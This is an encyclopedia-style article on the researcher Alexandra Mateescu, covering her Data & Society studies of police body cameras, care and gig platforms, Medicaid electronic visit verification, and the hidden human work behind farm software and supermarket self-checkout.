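# Alexandra Mateescu: research on labor and technology at Data &amp; Society

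## Education, early jobs and work at Data & Society

Alexandra Mateescu is a researcher who studies how apps, monitoring systems and artificial intelligence change low-wage and undervalued work. An anthropologist by training, she works at Data & Society, a research institute in New York that examines the social effects of data-centric technologies. She helped found Labor Futures, its program on technology and work. She has written about nannies and home care workers who find or log their jobs through apps, store staff who tend self-checkout machines, and fashion models whose images companies feed into AI systems. Most of this research is based on long interviews rather than surveys or experiments.

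### From anthropology to service jobs

Mateescu holds a bachelor's and a master's degree in anthropology from the University of Chicago, according to her fellowship profile, Siegel Family Endowment's *Alexandra Mateescu*. The Org's *Alexandra Claudia Mateescu*, a page on a website of company organization charts, is the only source for the dates, and lists the bachelor's in 2011 and the master's in 2013. Before she turned to work as a subject, she was interested in museums, states and collective memory as a master's student, she recalled in an April 2026 interview, Siegel Family Endowment's *Alexandra Mateescu on Workers’ Experience of Technology, Worker Power, and Finding Hope*.

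She graduated into a poor job market and took service jobs as a cashier, nanny, call center worker and tutor. She now describes some of this as gig work from before the apps took off. In the interview she refused to separate those years from her research: "I was a worker—and I still am a worker." Her first large labor study later dealt partly with nannies and other domestic workers, and her program invited call center workers, among others, to discuss AI in 2024.

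She joined Data & Society, then a new organization, as a research assistant in about 2014. Her colleagues studied surveillance and civil rights, finance, and the criminal legal system, and she credits them with much of what she learned. Her first publications were about the police.

### Police cameras and social media

In August 2014, a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown. The protests that followed led to calls for police to wear body cameras, and that December President Obama proposed $75 million in federal matching funds to help buy 50,000 of them. Mateescu set out to review what was known about the cameras with Alex Rosenblat and danah boyd, the founder of Data & Society.

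*Police Body-Worn Cameras* (Mateescu, Rosenblat and boyd, 2015) found no large-scale, systematic study of the cameras, only small local ones. Even the number of departments using them was uncertain. When the Police Executive Research Forum surveyed 500 departments in 2013, 254 replied, and 63 of those had cameras. Data & Society's summary, *Inquiring into police body cams* (2015), published with the paper, reported some modest benefits from the pilots, such as politer encounters and fewer fraudulent complaints against officers. There was no conclusive evidence that cameras would reduce the deaths of Black men at the hands of police, which many supporters hoped they would do.

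Much of the paper is about how recordings differ from the events they record. A chest camera misses what an officer sees when turning his or her head. Some models save the half minute before the officer presses the button, which can show what led up to a confrontation, while others save only what follows. Viewers also disagree about what footage shows. In *Scott v. Harris*, a driver sued an officer who had rammed his car during a chase and left him quadriplegic. The US Supreme Court held that dashboard footage so discredited the driver's account that no reasonable jury could believe it. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues showed the same footage to 1,350 members of the public, and African Americans, people on low incomes and Democrats were more likely than others to side with the driver. The study used one video, shot from a car, and its viewers were not jurors who had heard testimony,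 but it still supports Mateescu and colleagues' more limited point that footage does not settle a dispute by itself.

A shorter passage of the paper anticipates Mateescu's later work by treating the officer as an employee under surveillance. Officers might stop using their discretion if they know a supervisor may review every shift. The American Civil Liberties Union had warned that managers could search the footage for minor violations by union activists and whistleblowers. San Diego's police department had ruled out using the recordings for general performance review. Mateescu and her two co-authors asked, without settling the question, whether such rules, which protect officers from petty discipline, might also make it harder to hold them accountable. She has since asked similar questions about care workers, drivers and warehouse staff, who seldom have the union protection that police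 officers have.

Data & Society updated the camera paper for its 2015 conference on data and civil rights. Mateescu, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Data & Civil Rights*, wrote a primer on police use of social media for the same conference. They cited a 2014 online survey in which 80 percent of law enforcement professionals used social media to gather intelligence, while most lacked any policy on using it in investigations. Mateescu, Rosenblat and boyd also presented the camera argument in *Dreams of Accountability, Guaranteed Surveillance*, an article in the journal *Surveillance & Society*.

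### Why colleagues formed the Labor Futures program

Data & Society had been interested in work from the start. In *Understanding Fair Labor Practices in a Networked Age* (October 2014), Kneese, Rosenblat and boyd examined how crowdsourcing and other internet tools were changing jobs. The institute held a one-day summit on platform labor in September 2015, and Rosenblat published essays that year on how Uber manages drivers through its app.

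A gig platform is a company whose app or website connects workers with customers for separate jobs, usually without employing the workers. Uber and Lyft, which arrange car rides, were the best-known examples. In the United States, many protections, including the federal minimum wage, apply to employees, and drivers whom a company classes as independent contractors largely go without them. The companies presented this arrangement as freedom, saying workers would be their own bosses and choose their own hours. Mateescu remembers the platforms being sold as a route to economic emancipation.

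Mateescu says in the Siegel Family Endowment interview that contesting that story was a major reason she and her colleagues formed the Labor Futures program. They suspected that the apps were a means of control and that employers were using them to change the terms of work. Looking back, she calls the companies' promises "very false". Rosenblat was more guarded at the time. In a November 2016 article for *Harvard Business Review*, which Data & Society summarizes in *Labor Futures*, she judged the effects on workers to be mixed, with apparent benefits for people earning supplementary income. Both judgments can be right if they concern different people. Flexible hours are worth more to someone supplementing a salary than to someone who relies on the app to pay the rent, and an average over all drivers would not show this difference.

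Mateescu is a founding member of the program. Its director, Aiha Nguyen, came to research from organizing. Nguyen spent more than a decade in community and worker advocacy, including a period at the Los Angeles Alliance for a New Economy, where she worked to raise standards for service workers, according to her Data & Society staff profile, *Aiha Nguyen*. Data & Society introduced her as engagement lead of the program, then called "Social Instabilities in Labor Futures", in a September 2018 notice for a book talk, *Gigged* (2018).

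In *Labor Futures*, its current description of the program, Data & Society rejects the assumption that workers are "merely passive recipients of technology" and promises to create openings for workers to shape the tools they use. Research can test whether workers are passive in this way, but the promise openly commits the program to the workers' side of the employment relationship. That commitment is likely to influence which questions the researchers ask and whom they ask first.

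Within the program Mateescu's projects moved outward from ride-hailing. With the sociologist Julia Ticona, and with Rosenblat, she studied gig work that women do, at a time when most discussion was about male drivers. With Madeleine Clare Elish she examined the human work behind farm software and self-checkout. In February 2019 she and Nguyen published two short explainers for a general audience. One covered algorithmic management, in which software takes over tasks of a supervisor such as assigning and evaluating work. The other sorted workplace monitoring into four trends:

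- tools that predict or flag behavior
- the collection of biometric and health data
- remote monitoring and time-tracking
- gamification (the use of scores and contests to push people to work harder) together with algorithmic management

Later reports with Nguyen turned to generative AI.

### What interviews can and cannot establish

Qualitative researchers work with accounts and observations rather than counts. They ask open questions of people who have lived with the thing under study, let them talk about what they find important, and compare the transcripts to find patterns and exceptions. *Beyond Disruption* (Ticona, Mateescu and Rosenblat, 2018), a report on gig work, drew on interviews with more than 100 domestic and ride-hailing workers in large US cities. Mateescu's *Electronic Visit Verification*, a later and much smaller study, relied on advocates, activists and twenty workers and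 service recipients to describe the systems, often phone apps, that record when and where a publicly funded home care visit takes place.

Interviews with twenty people are enough to establish that a problem exists and to trace how it arises. If an app requires a location check at the client's home, a care worker can explain what happens when the client wants to go out, which payroll records don't show. But twenty interviews can't establish what share of home care workers have the same trouble, or whether the earlier paper timesheets were worse. That would require a random sample, or a comparison of similar workers with and without the app. Who agrees to talk also matters, because people with a grievance may be more willing to be interviewed.

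Talking with workers is most useful when it corrects the researcher's own sense of what is important. Mateescu told the Siegel Family Endowment that the newest technologies are often not the ones that come up in her conversations with workers. Timekeeping software, which is old and unglamorous, comes up a lot, and she links it to wage theft (employers' failure to pay what they owe) in many industries. She concludes that a tool's sophistication is a poor guide to how much it affects people day to day. The conversations support that conclusion well, because a few clear cases are enough to undermine the assumed link between the two. They are weaker evidence that timekeeping software costs workers more than, say, automated scheduling. Pay records would be needed to make that comparison.

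Mateescu's most general claim is that employers tend to try out tools of surveillance and control first in jobs that society undervalues, and that the tools then spread to other occupations. Interviews alone can't establish this. Each of her studies documents part of that spread in one kind of work. To show that tools usually spread in this direction, a researcher would also have to look for and count those that began in offices or hospitals and later reached less valued jobs. In 2015, Mateescu and her co-authors criticized the case for police cameras for its lack of large-scale evidence, and the same standard applies to her claim.

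### Newsletter, journalism and workshops

Since 2018 Mateescu has run *Updates in Labor & Tech*, a newsletter that covers news and scholarship from around the world every two weeks. In 2021 she guest-edited "Automating Care", a series in *The Guardian*, with Virginia Eubanks, who writes about technology and poverty. According to Mateescu's Data & Society staff profile, *Alexandra Mateescu*, they worked with the paper's journalists on eight articles about racial and gender inequality in care systems. Eubanks says they worked on the series between March and August of that year.

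The two also wrote for it. In *‘Care Bots’ Are on the Rise and Replacing Human Caregivers*, Mateescu and Eubanks (2021) told readers to expect code and algorithms rather than robot butlers. On July 28 they published an article on an app that put American caregivers under digital surveillance, and Mateescu's full report on the subject came out that November. Reporters also ask Mateescu for comment. In October 2025 she told *HuffPost* that the idea of AI personhood was "a marketing exercise and a legal maneuver".

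"Research in itself does not effect change," Mateescu said in the 2026 interview, and over the years the program has put more of its effort into bringing people together. She and her colleagues run hands-on workshops with workers and labor unions, and she hosted an event on care and surveillance that brought care workers together with their clients. Many workers do not know what their employer records about them, so workshop participants start by asking what data the employer collects and how it is used in decisions. They then discuss what they could do with that information. On this point Mateescu is wary of her own field's habits, and she asks what transparency accomplishes and when it stops being helpful to treat a workplace conflict as a technology problem.

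The largest recent gathering was an online workshop on generative AI and work for researchers and practitioners, which Nguyen, Mateescu and their colleague Anuli Akanegbu held on May 8 and 9, 2025. As they describe in Data & Society's *What is Work Worth?* (2025), they limited it to 50 participants, including lawyers, designers, artists and organizers, and chose 15 projects for discussion, of which seven were drafts and eight were hands-on sessions. The workshop continued a series of conversations from 2024 with performers, therapists, coders, platform workers and others about AI in their workplaces.

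It is hard to say whether any of this has changed working conditions. Mateescu credits workers and their unions with gains in the same period, including campaigns against tip theft and subminimum pay on gig platforms, and the AI principles that nurses' and communications workers' unions have written.

### Present position

Mateescu remains a researcher in the Labor Futures program. She has also been a research fellow of the Siegel Family Endowment, a foundation, in its 2024–25 and 2025–26 cohorts, hosted by Data & Society. Her Data & Society staff profile is out of date. It lists *Challenging Worker Datafication*, an explainer from November 2023, as her most recent publication, although it links to her later studies of fashion models and of the AI industry. It also lists the fashion research as her current project. According to Convergence's 2026 author note, she is now working with others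 on a multi-year study of how workers in different industries relate to AI.

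## Studies of care workers: gig platforms and electronic visit verification

Julia Ticona led *Beyond Disruption*, the June 2018 report on gig work that was Mateescu's first large study of labor. Ticona was then a postdoctoral scholar at Data & Society and about to join the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication. In *Move Over Uber*, an NPR radio interview, Ticona said that what people knew about technology and the gig economy had been "a men's story up until now" and that the project was a chance to focus on women.

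Alex Rosenblat's nine-month study of Uber drivers, listed on her author page in the APO research library, covered the men's side of gig work. Uber promoted its drivers as free entrepreneurs, but its app held them to a fairly standardized service. Mateescu had worked as a nanny, and she recalls that hardly anyone had written about care platforms.

The three researchers compared nannies, elder care workers and housecleaners with ridehail drivers because they thought Uber had become a misleading model for all gig work. Domestic work has a different workforce, different regulation and a much longer history of bad treatment. Women used to do most of it unpaid, and in the United States those who do it for pay have typically been women of color, many of them immigrants. The comparison also helps separate problems caused by the app from those that come with the job, which is hard to do by talking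 only to nannies.

The team held more than 100 interviews, mainly in New York, Atlanta and Washington, DC. The interviews took place between spring and winter 2017, according to the authors' summary, which the legal blog barnoldlaw (2018) reprinted in *Disruption*. The researchers also watched the online groups where these workers trade advice and complaints.

### How workers get jobs on each kind of platform

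Ticona and colleagues distinguish two main types of platform. An on-demand platform such as Uber matches worker and client itself. A marketplace platform such as Care.com shows clients a ranked list of candidates and lets them choose. Ticona, Mateescu and Gao (2018) explained to a policy audience in *Technology and the Changing Nature of Low-Wage Work* that the two types also make money differently. On-demand platforms charge fees, while marketplaces sell subscriptions on top of a free basic service.

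Care workers on Care.com have to attract clients' attention to get hired. One interviewee, whom the researchers call "Gloria", handled this for her mother, an elder care worker in her sixties who had not grown up with the technology. Gloria took the photograph, filled in the profile and answered the first messages, and her mother came to the phone only when a client wanted to talk. How quickly a worker replies affects her ranking, and accepting credit cards or signing up for mobile alerts can affect it too. These factors have little to do with looking after an old person, but workers with a slow internet connection or without help like Gloria's start lower in the ranking because of them.

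Once a family hires a worker, the company is largely uninvolved. Ticona said in The Nation's *What Happens When Care Work Comes on Demand?* that Care.com encourages families to pay on the books but doesn't enforce it. The family can publicly review the worker, who can't review them in return. If the family disputes her hours, she usually has to resolve it with them or go without the disputed pay.

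Uber drivers don't need a profile to attract passengers. The app sends them ride requests with few details, and they risk a penalty for declining. It records how they brake and accelerate, and passengers rate them. Drivers can lose access to work if their average rating falls too low. The platform handles payment, but drivers make up for its mistakes. For example, drivers told the researchers that they sometimes mark themselves as arrived while still a block away, to work around incorrect information in the app.

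Some platforms mix the two types. Handy, a cleaning service, gives its workers profiles but also dispatches them and handles their pay. A cleaner called "Takarah" in the study was disputing a $15 fee over a client who had said she was late and then canceled. She owed another $40 for canceling a job when her daughter was unwell. After those fees, a four-hour job paying $60 would leave her with $5. An hourly employee who stays home with a sick child may lose the day's wages, but she doesn't normally owe her employer money for it.

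### Ratings and safety

A bad review does more damage to a nanny than to a driver. Ticona explained to Kelly that a successful care worker may have only a few regular families, and so lacks the 120 reviews that would average out a bad one. A one-star review lowers an otherwise perfect five-star average to 4.97 if there are 120 reviews in total, but to 4.2 if there are five.

The authors treat safety and reputation as a trade-off. "Dora", a young Black housecleaner, had a client who watched her the whole time she worked. She thought about leaving but hesitated because clients who made her uncomfortable had given her low ratings before. Another cleaner failed to leave a client's key in the agreed place. The client reported it missing, and the platform suspended the cleaner. The client's address disappeared from the app, so she could not return the key. It took her two months to get her account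 back.

In response, TaskRabbit told NPR that it tells workers to leave any unsafe situation and offers live chat, and Care.com said it had a dedicated safety team. Ticona thought the fault lay partly with the companies and partly with workers not seeking the available help, because newcomers often don't know the rules and can't be sure the app will protect them from a retaliatory rating.

However, workers saw some tracking as protection. Some drivers felt safer in risky neighborhoods because the platform had a record of who the passenger was. "Rob", who worked through TaskRabbit, kept his messages and before-and-after photographs in the app's chat in case a client later claimed that the toilet wasn't clean. But these workers had no reliable way to use the record in their own defense.

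Workers of color, undocumented workers and others with less social standing said they felt more closely scrutinized on marketplaces, and care workers of color felt more pressure to manage their image because of stereotypes. The interviews are good evidence of that pressure, but determining whether clients rate a Black nanny lower than a white one for the same work would require the platforms' own data.

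Online groups helped with everyday problems but rarely led to organizing, partly because nannies in the same group work for different families. The Annenberg School for Communication's *When Child Care and Domestic Gig Workers Have Problems* describes later research in which Ticona and a colleague found that care workers and their clients both posted complaints on public review sites and both wanted reform.

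### The argument of "Trusted Strangers"

In *Trusted Strangers*, an article in *New Media & Society*, Ticona and Mateescu (2018) argue that care platforms present themselves as making domestic work more formal. Much of this work was already informal, and the platforms promise to bring order to a hidden market by making workers visible. Critics of Uber often feared the opposite, that platforms would replace jobs that carry legal protections with casual ones.

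Ticona and Mateescu analyzed how the platforms describe themselves and interviewed workers who use them. They call the companies "cultural entrepreneurs", meaning that the companies use ideas about how workers should be categorized and build those categories into their sites. Families get more information about strangers they may let into their homes. Workers give up privacy but get no contract or payroll record in return, so being more visible doesn't make their jobs formal. Ticona and Mateescu conclude that this visibility serves companies and clients and worsens existing inequalities among workers.

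The claim about formal employment is convincing, because a company that lets families decide whether to pay off the books has not formalized the job. The claim about inequality needs evidence about which workers appear where in the rankings. Fetterolf later took up that question in *It's Crowded at the Bottom* by analyzing 60 Care.com profiles, and noted that no earlier study had examined the profiles themselves.

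### How much depends on the worker's other income

The sociologist Juliet Schor has another explanation for why some gig workers fare so much better than others. For *Dependence and precarity in the platform economy* (2020), Schor, Attwood-Charles and colleagues interviewed 112 people, mostly around Boston, who earned money through Airbnb, Turo (a car rental site), TaskRabbit, Uber, Lyft and the delivery services Postmates and Favor. The researchers grouped these workers by how much they needed the money. A quarter relied on a platform for all or most of their living, 42 percent for part of it, and a third treated the income as extra.

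People earning extra money were more satisfied, generally earned more per hour and felt free to break rules. "Tamara", a Postmates courier with another job and a working husband, refused to get out of her car after dark and made customers come down to her. "Charles", who had a criminal record and few other options, was rear-ended during a delivery and finished it despite complaining of whiplash. Both couriers used the same sort of app. Schor and colleagues conclude that how much an algorithm controls workers depends on their market situation, and they criticize accounts that attribute too much to the technology. Schor (2021), in *Dependence and Heterogeneity in the Platform Labour Force*, adds that much of the software's power over workers comes from their fear of losing the income.

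Both studies reject Uber as the model for all platforms, and both found workers putting up with danger to protect their ratings. Ticona, Mateescu and Rosenblat start with what the platform does and with the history of the occupation, including its history of race and gender, whereas Schor and colleagues start with workers' household budgets.

Dora and Tamara show why it is hard to choose between these explanations. Both are young Black women who had reason to fear a bad rating, but only Tamara felt able to ignore it. She didn't depend on the money, which fits Schor's account. But she also said she liked the work because she didn't have to go into customers' houses, and a housecleaner can't avoid that.

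Schor's sample can't settle the question for care workers. It included no one from a care directory, more than two-thirds of those interviewed were men, and nearly three-quarters had a college degree. The authors also concede they had too few people on each platform to separate the effect of dependence from that of social class. The most useful next study would compare nannies on the same site who have another income with those who don't.

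Conditions have also changed since the Boston interviews, which began in 2013. At that time, Favor's couriers could sometimes get a guaranteed $15 an hour. Human Rights Watch later listed Favor among seven platforms that set pay unilaterally, six of which do so with algorithms that workers can't inspect.

### How electronic visit verification works

Mateescu's 2021 report concerns home care workers paid through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for Americans on low incomes. The law requires these workers to be monitored. In late 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which obliges states to use electronic visit verification (EVV). As MACPAC's *Electronic Visit Verification for Personal Care Services* (2019) explains, the rule covers all Medicaid personal care (help with daily activities such as washing, dressing and eating) that involves a visit to the client's home.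 States that miss the deadlines face financial penalties.

In a workshop for Arkansas care providers, AFMC (2021) listed six things an electronic visit verification system has to record: the type of service, the client, the worker, the date, the place, and the start and end times. A worker using a phone app clocks in on arrival, the phone logs her location, and she clocks out at the end. Software then converts the minutes into billing units. Under Arkansas Department of Human Services rules, a visit of 8 to 22 minutes counts as one unit and a visit of 23 to 37 minutes as two. The system flags exceptions, such as a visit longer than the client's authorization allows.

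Before EVV, most workers filled in a timesheet or web form afterward, which the client also signed, according to Shestack's *Electronic Visit Verification Surveils Homecare Workers and Clients*. Recording in real time leaves much less room for a forgotten clock-in or a dead phone.

Congress asked for a "minimally" burdensome system, but Mateescu found that state policies and software designs added far more invasive features than the law required. One is geofencing, which uses GPS to draw a boundary around the client's home and flags any worker who clocks in or out outside it. Some systems also check the worker's identity biometrically.

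### What workers and clients told Mateescu

One case in Mateescu's report, which Shestack retells, is that of Rafaela, the registered caregiver for her mother, Ana. Rafaela also has two young children, and on some days the only way to look after everyone is to bring Ana to Rafaela's house. The app flags those visits, even though Ana is getting her care and nobody is cheating, because its designers assumed that care happens at the client's address.

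Tracking the worker therefore also tracks the client. Mateescu describes an "ambient criminalization" in which people rearrange their days to prove that they aren't defrauding the program. In *An app to track home health care aides has unintended effects* (McCarty Carino, 2021), Virginia Eubanks recounts a similar case from her reporting with Mateescu for *The Guardian*. A disabled man and his care worker stopped for a meal after a late doctor's appointment, and the next morning the worker's agency called to ask why she had clocked out at Pizza Hut.

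Eubanks also described an Arkansas worker whose first paycheck after she began using the app, $900 for two weeks' work, went missing. Her client, LeDanté Walker, used up his savings to support her. Arkansas and its contractor replied that they had solved the early problems and that the geofencing messages were for information only. Eubanks said that workers were still reporting missing pay in late July 2021.

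In a later article, *Working against the Clock*, Mateescu (2024) argues that EVV also lets the state separate paid from unpaid care more precisely. A daughter who looks after her mother all day may be paid for only part of that time. Paper timesheets left the boundary between paid and unpaid care vague, but with an app she has to mark it in real time.

Other research has reached similar conclusions. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, interviewed 12 clients and 8 workers in Ohio, Illinois and Texas and found that EVV sometimes reduced the quality and quantity of care. Shestack gives the example of a worker who has to log in first and so can't immediately help a client who needs the bathroom. In a 2020 survey by the National Council on Independent Living, a disability rights organization, a third of respondents said they stayed home more because of EVV. The survey may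 have attracted people with complaints, so the true share could well be lower. But the same effect appears in separate interviews and has an obvious cause, and it is serious in a program meant to keep people out of institutions.

### The case for EVV and the rules in 2026

A Medicaid column in the Healthcare Journal of Arkansas (2021) gives officials' two arguments for EVV: it protects clients by confirming that someone came, and it guards against fraud. Missed visits are dangerous for a person who can't get out of bed alone. Some agencies like the system too. The owners of one home care company said in the Healthcare Journal of Arkansas (2022) that it ran very smoothly after some growing pains.

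The projected savings from EVV were modest. In *The Real Story Behind Electronic Visit Verification*, the disability advocate Carr reports that the Congressional Budget Office projected savings of $290 million over ten years. Carr considers the fraud problem a myth and notes reports that EVV vendors lobbied for the rule. Mateescu's objection doesn't depend on fraud being rare. In a policy brief with Serena Oduro and Brittany Smith, Mateescu argues that governments are using technical fixes to police people on benefits instead of consulting them, and that the systems lack transparency and a proper means of appeal. This argument is strong against the way states built EVV but weaker against verifying visits at all, because a state could confirm that a worker came without geofencing the client's home.

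States have since moved toward stricter enforcement. The federal requirements took full effect for personal care in 2021 and for home health care in 2024, after one-year extensions ran out, according to *Medicaid and Electronic Visit Verification*, a set of slides from May 2026 by the Michigan HomeCare & Hospice Association. Since April 1, 2026, Missouri has refused to pay claims that require EVV but lack a matching electronic record. Ohio, North Carolina and Texas have similar rules, and the federal Medicaid agency encourages them.

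That agency also advised Maine to look into providers with unusually many visits entered or adjusted by hand. This could catch fraud, but it could also cast suspicion on the corrections workers make when the app fails, the situation Mateescu described in 2021. Ten years after the law passed, the national home care association was still asking for a government study of whether EVV had saved money and whether states had kept it minimally burdensome.

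### Do these tools spread to other jobs?

Mateescu's broader claim is that monitoring starts in undervalued jobs and then spreads. EVV is good evidence that it starts there. Congress could have relied on closer audits of agencies' billing, but it chose to track some of the lowest-paid workers in health care, most of them women of color.

There is less evidence that the tools then spread to other workers. EVV reached home health care, which includes visits by nurses, after personal care, but Congress scheduled both steps in the same law, so the expansion was planned from the start and doesn't show the tool catching on. The industry is now lobbying to exempt home health care, the better-regarded work, from the mandate, while asking only for lighter rules for personal care.

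*Beyond Disruption* also can't show whether monitoring spreads from low-paid work to other jobs, because its interviews all took place within one year and covered only low-paid occupations. Mateescu said in 2026 that many employers now treat the gig economy as an "aspirational template", and monitoring has reached other jobs. Fox (2024) used Reddit posts and interviews to study layered surveillance across sectors, including remote work, and found workers worried about their privacy and unsure how their employers used the systems. To connect the workers in Fox's study to Takarah or Rafaela, researchers would have to trace where those workers' employers got the software and the idea to use it.

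## "AI in Context": the human work behind farm software and self-checkout

Mateescu and Elish (2019) say that their research for *AI in Context* began at a suburban supermarket, where one of them (they don't say which) put bananas on a self-checkout scanner and the screen immediately showed the weight and price. When a cashier came over to clear a later error, the researcher remarked on how clever the machine was to recognize fruit. The cashier laughed, because she had seen the bananas from her workstation and entered the code herself.

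Care platforms had made workers more visible to clients, but at the checkout a worker did her job so unobtrusively that a researcher who studies technology credited the machine. Mateescu and Elish call people like this cashier "human infrastructure", meaning people whose work an automated system needs to function properly. The work may be as small as changing a battery. Customers do some of it too, as when they speak slowly or hide an accent so that a smart speaker will understand them. Mateescu and Elish concede that scholars may have overused the word "infrastructure", which usually refers to roads and power grids. They kept it partly because it sounds wrong for people, which fits automation's tendency to treat people as interchangeable parts.

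Madeleine Clare Elish, also an anthropologist, had finished her doctorate at Columbia University in 2018 and was a research lead at Data & Society, where she headed the AI on the Ground initiative. A few days after the study came out in January 2019, Elish (2019) joked in *Data & Society AI in Context Report*, a message to a mailing list of people interested in maintenance work, that she was "preaching to the choir". Historians had long described how machines sold as labor-saving created new work that nobody paid for or noticed. Ruth Schwartz Cowan had made that case about household appliances in 1983. Mateescu and Elish were writing for a wider public, and they added two new cases and a vocabulary.

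### Integration and reconfiguration

"AI in Context" makes two main claims. The first is that people should speak of integrating a technology rather than deploying it. "Deploy" is a military word that suggests dropping a finished tool into place, while "integrate" draws attention to what the tool has to fit into, such as the habits, skills and buildings of the people who will use it. The second is that automation mostly reconfigures jobs rather than replacing the people who do them. Asking only whether cashiers will disappear overlooks what is happening to the cashiers who are still there.

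The first claim is advice about wording, so it should be judged by whether it helps people notice things they would otherwise miss. The second is partly a claim about employment, so later employment figures could be evidence against it.

Mateescu and Elish did a small amount of fieldwork in the winter and spring of 2018, with 15 interviews and about 10 hours of observations. They talked to visitors at the National Farm Machinery Show in Louisville, Kentucky, and to unionized workers and managers at grocery stores in Los Angeles. Some of the farm research dates from 2016. They also reviewed trade publications, general media and academic research.

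### What farm software asks of farmers

The farmers in the study grow commodity crops such as corn and soybeans on family-owned farms in the Midwest and mid-Atlantic. Vendors were offering them "precision agriculture", which means managing each part of a field according to data about it. A combine harvester with GPS records how much grain it takes from each spot. Software maps the differences and analyzes possible causes such as soil, water or fungus. Other equipment then varies the fertilizer or pesticide from patch to patch.

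Each of these steps depends on things the vendor doesn't supply. "Ruth", a farmer from North Dakota, asked an analyst at the Louisville show whether rural internet could support the technology. He answered that it couldn't yet, but demand would bring supply. Farmers may also have to rearrange fields to suit new machines, or move barns and silos so that sensors get good readings.

Mateescu and Elish found that these tools do more to make each acre more efficient than to save labor. The tools often add work, because the farmer has to interpret the data and figure out whether a better harvest came from the software or from the rain. A market analyst told the researchers that farmers get about one chance a year to test a tool, and that the weather differs each time. A farmer could treat two halves of a field differently in the same season, but that would account only for the weather, not for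 differences in soil, and would add more work.

Many farmers respond by not using the software they have. An industry analyst pointed out that most John Deere equipment comes with the software installed, so official adoption figures probably overstate use. "Matt", in his early twenties, was happy to have a screen in the tractor, while the uncle he works for found it mentally tiring. A farmer from Indiana wished he could be out in the fields more but said his time was worth more at the computer.

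Large farms can better afford to experiment. Mateescu and Elish note that even a 0.25 percent rise in yield can be worth a huge sum to a big operation. It would bring in $50,000 on a $20 million crop but $500 on a $200,000 crop, and the small farmer may need just as many hours to learn the software. This is the best-supported part of the farm chapter because it follows from simple arithmetic rather than a handful of interviews.

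Other parts are less clearly about software. Farmers complained about price shocks and about investment funds that trade in crops, and one speaker in Louisville told them to swim with the sharks rather than be the sea lions that sharks eat. Farmers would face most of these pressures even without data tools.

### Minding the machines at the supermarket

Self-checkout became common in the 1990s, and unions feared that it would eliminate cashiers. Mateescu and Elish found cashiers doing a different and often harder job. "Lisa", who had worked in grocery stores for 24 years, supervised self-checkout machines at a busy Ralphs supermarket. The store had four machines on one side and six on the other, and she hated working the side with six. Shoppers who got stuck usually froze rather than asking for help, so Lisa had to notice from their posture and step in, often just to point out the "Credit"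 button. Meanwhile, other customers came to her with questions, and she couldn't leave her post to help them.

A sales manager said the store wanted its most experienced cashiers "on these robots", meaning the self-checkout machines, because any item a shopper fails to scan is given away. Mateescu and Elish had guessed that stores would hold attendants liable for such thefts, but they report that retailers had generally accepted the losses as inevitable.

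Attendants also repaired the machines. "Luis", a cashier in his fifties, unjammed the cash dispensers because he had once repaired equipment for another company and managers were reluctant to call a technician. Repairs weren't in his job description. Mateescu and Elish describe new skills like his as usually unacknowledged and uncompensated. He was presumably paid his cashier's wage while he did the repairs, so their complaint is that he got nothing extra for the skilled work.

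Managers and cashiers disagreed about why stores had fewer staffed lanes. A store manager said the machines free a cashier to help elsewhere in the store, while a person remains available for anyone who wants one. A cashier said the store cut staff at the front and then deliberately let lines grow until frustrated customers gave in and used the machines.

Higher management's targets give some support to the cashier's account. One store was trying to get 30 percent of shoppers to use self-checkout, and workers complained that such targets kept rising. A company that has to push customers toward a machine can't say it is only meeting demand. However, the targets don't show that anyone deliberately left lanes empty. Staff turnover at one supermarket had reached 75 percent, and a store that keeps losing people will have unstaffed lanes even if its managers don't want them. Work schedules from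 before and after the machines arrived would help show whether managers left lanes empty on purpose.

Newer systems spread the same work across the whole store. An attendant at a row of self-checkout machines can see all of them, but with Kroger's Scan, Bag, Go, shoppers scan products in the aisles with a phone or handheld device. When the device showed an error, the shopper saw a message that help was on the way, and an employee had to use an imprecise GPS location to find the shopper, who had often wandered off.

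Mateescu and Elish acknowledge that a farmer can leave the data on the tractor, but a cashier has little or no say over which machines the store installs. In *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025) cite *AI in Context* on the hidden work of bridging the gap between what workplace AI is supposed to do and what it does. They list forced use among six ways AI projects fail in social work, home health care and teaching. They also offer an explanation that Mateescu and Elish only hint at. Employers who think little of a job's skills are more likely to believe that software can do it, and when the software fails they may blame the workers, whose standing then falls further.

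### How much the two cases can support

The study's fifteen interviews, split between two industries, are too few to show how common this hidden work is. All the store workers interviewed were unionized and in one city, and conditions may well be worse where there is no union. Readers have sometimes taken the study to be larger than it was. For example, *Research summary* (Royer, 2020), a digest for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes an examination of grocery stores "across the US".

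Mateescu and Elish also define AI very loosely, as roughly any computational system that does all or part of a task that a person has done or might do, which would include a pocket calculator. They chose this broad definition because the public and marketers use the term just as loosely, and they acknowledge that self-checkout doesn't rely on machine learning. They included self-checkout because it is typical of how retailers adopt technology, piece by piece on top of older systems, with staff smoothing out the problems, and because it had existed long enough to compare with the predictions people had made about it.

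That is a good reason for a claim about how managers introduce machines, but a weaker one for a claim about what AI will be able to do. In the bananas example, a camera that really could recognize fruit would take over the cashier's task, though it would not calm a confused customer or clear a jammed cash dispenser.

Elish's next study is better evidence on this point because it involved a system that makes predictions. She and Elizabeth Anne Watkins examined Sepsis Watch, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *The hidden work created by artificial intelligence programs*, Brown reports that Elish, by then a senior research scientist at Google, said the program had dramatically improved results for patients, but that nurses had to work out how to pass its risk scores to doctors and fit them into emergency department routines. The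 developers hadn't thought of this. So the need for integration work isn't limited to crude machines, and a tool that needs a lot of it can still be worth having.

In more than 400 news, academic and industry reports, Neff (*AI at Work*, 2020) found a similar gap between AI tools and the places that use them. Her team searched for reports of challenges and failures, so the number is weak evidence of how often integration goes smoothly.

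### Cashier jobs since 2019

To support their second claim, Mateescu and Elish wrote that the number of cashiers had grown nationally despite self-checkout. They compared this with what had happened to bank tellers. Cash machines had reduced the number of tellers in each branch, but banks opened more branches, and total teller jobs rose.

*AI in Context* was right about cashiers at the time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3,162,090 of them in its *1999 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and 3,596,630 in May 2019. The number has since fallen to 3,106,300 in 2025, about 490,000 fewer than in 2019, according to the bureau's August 2026 occupational profile, *Cashiers*. The 2025 figure comes from a series that covers a somewhat wider range of industries, so the true fall is probably at least that large.

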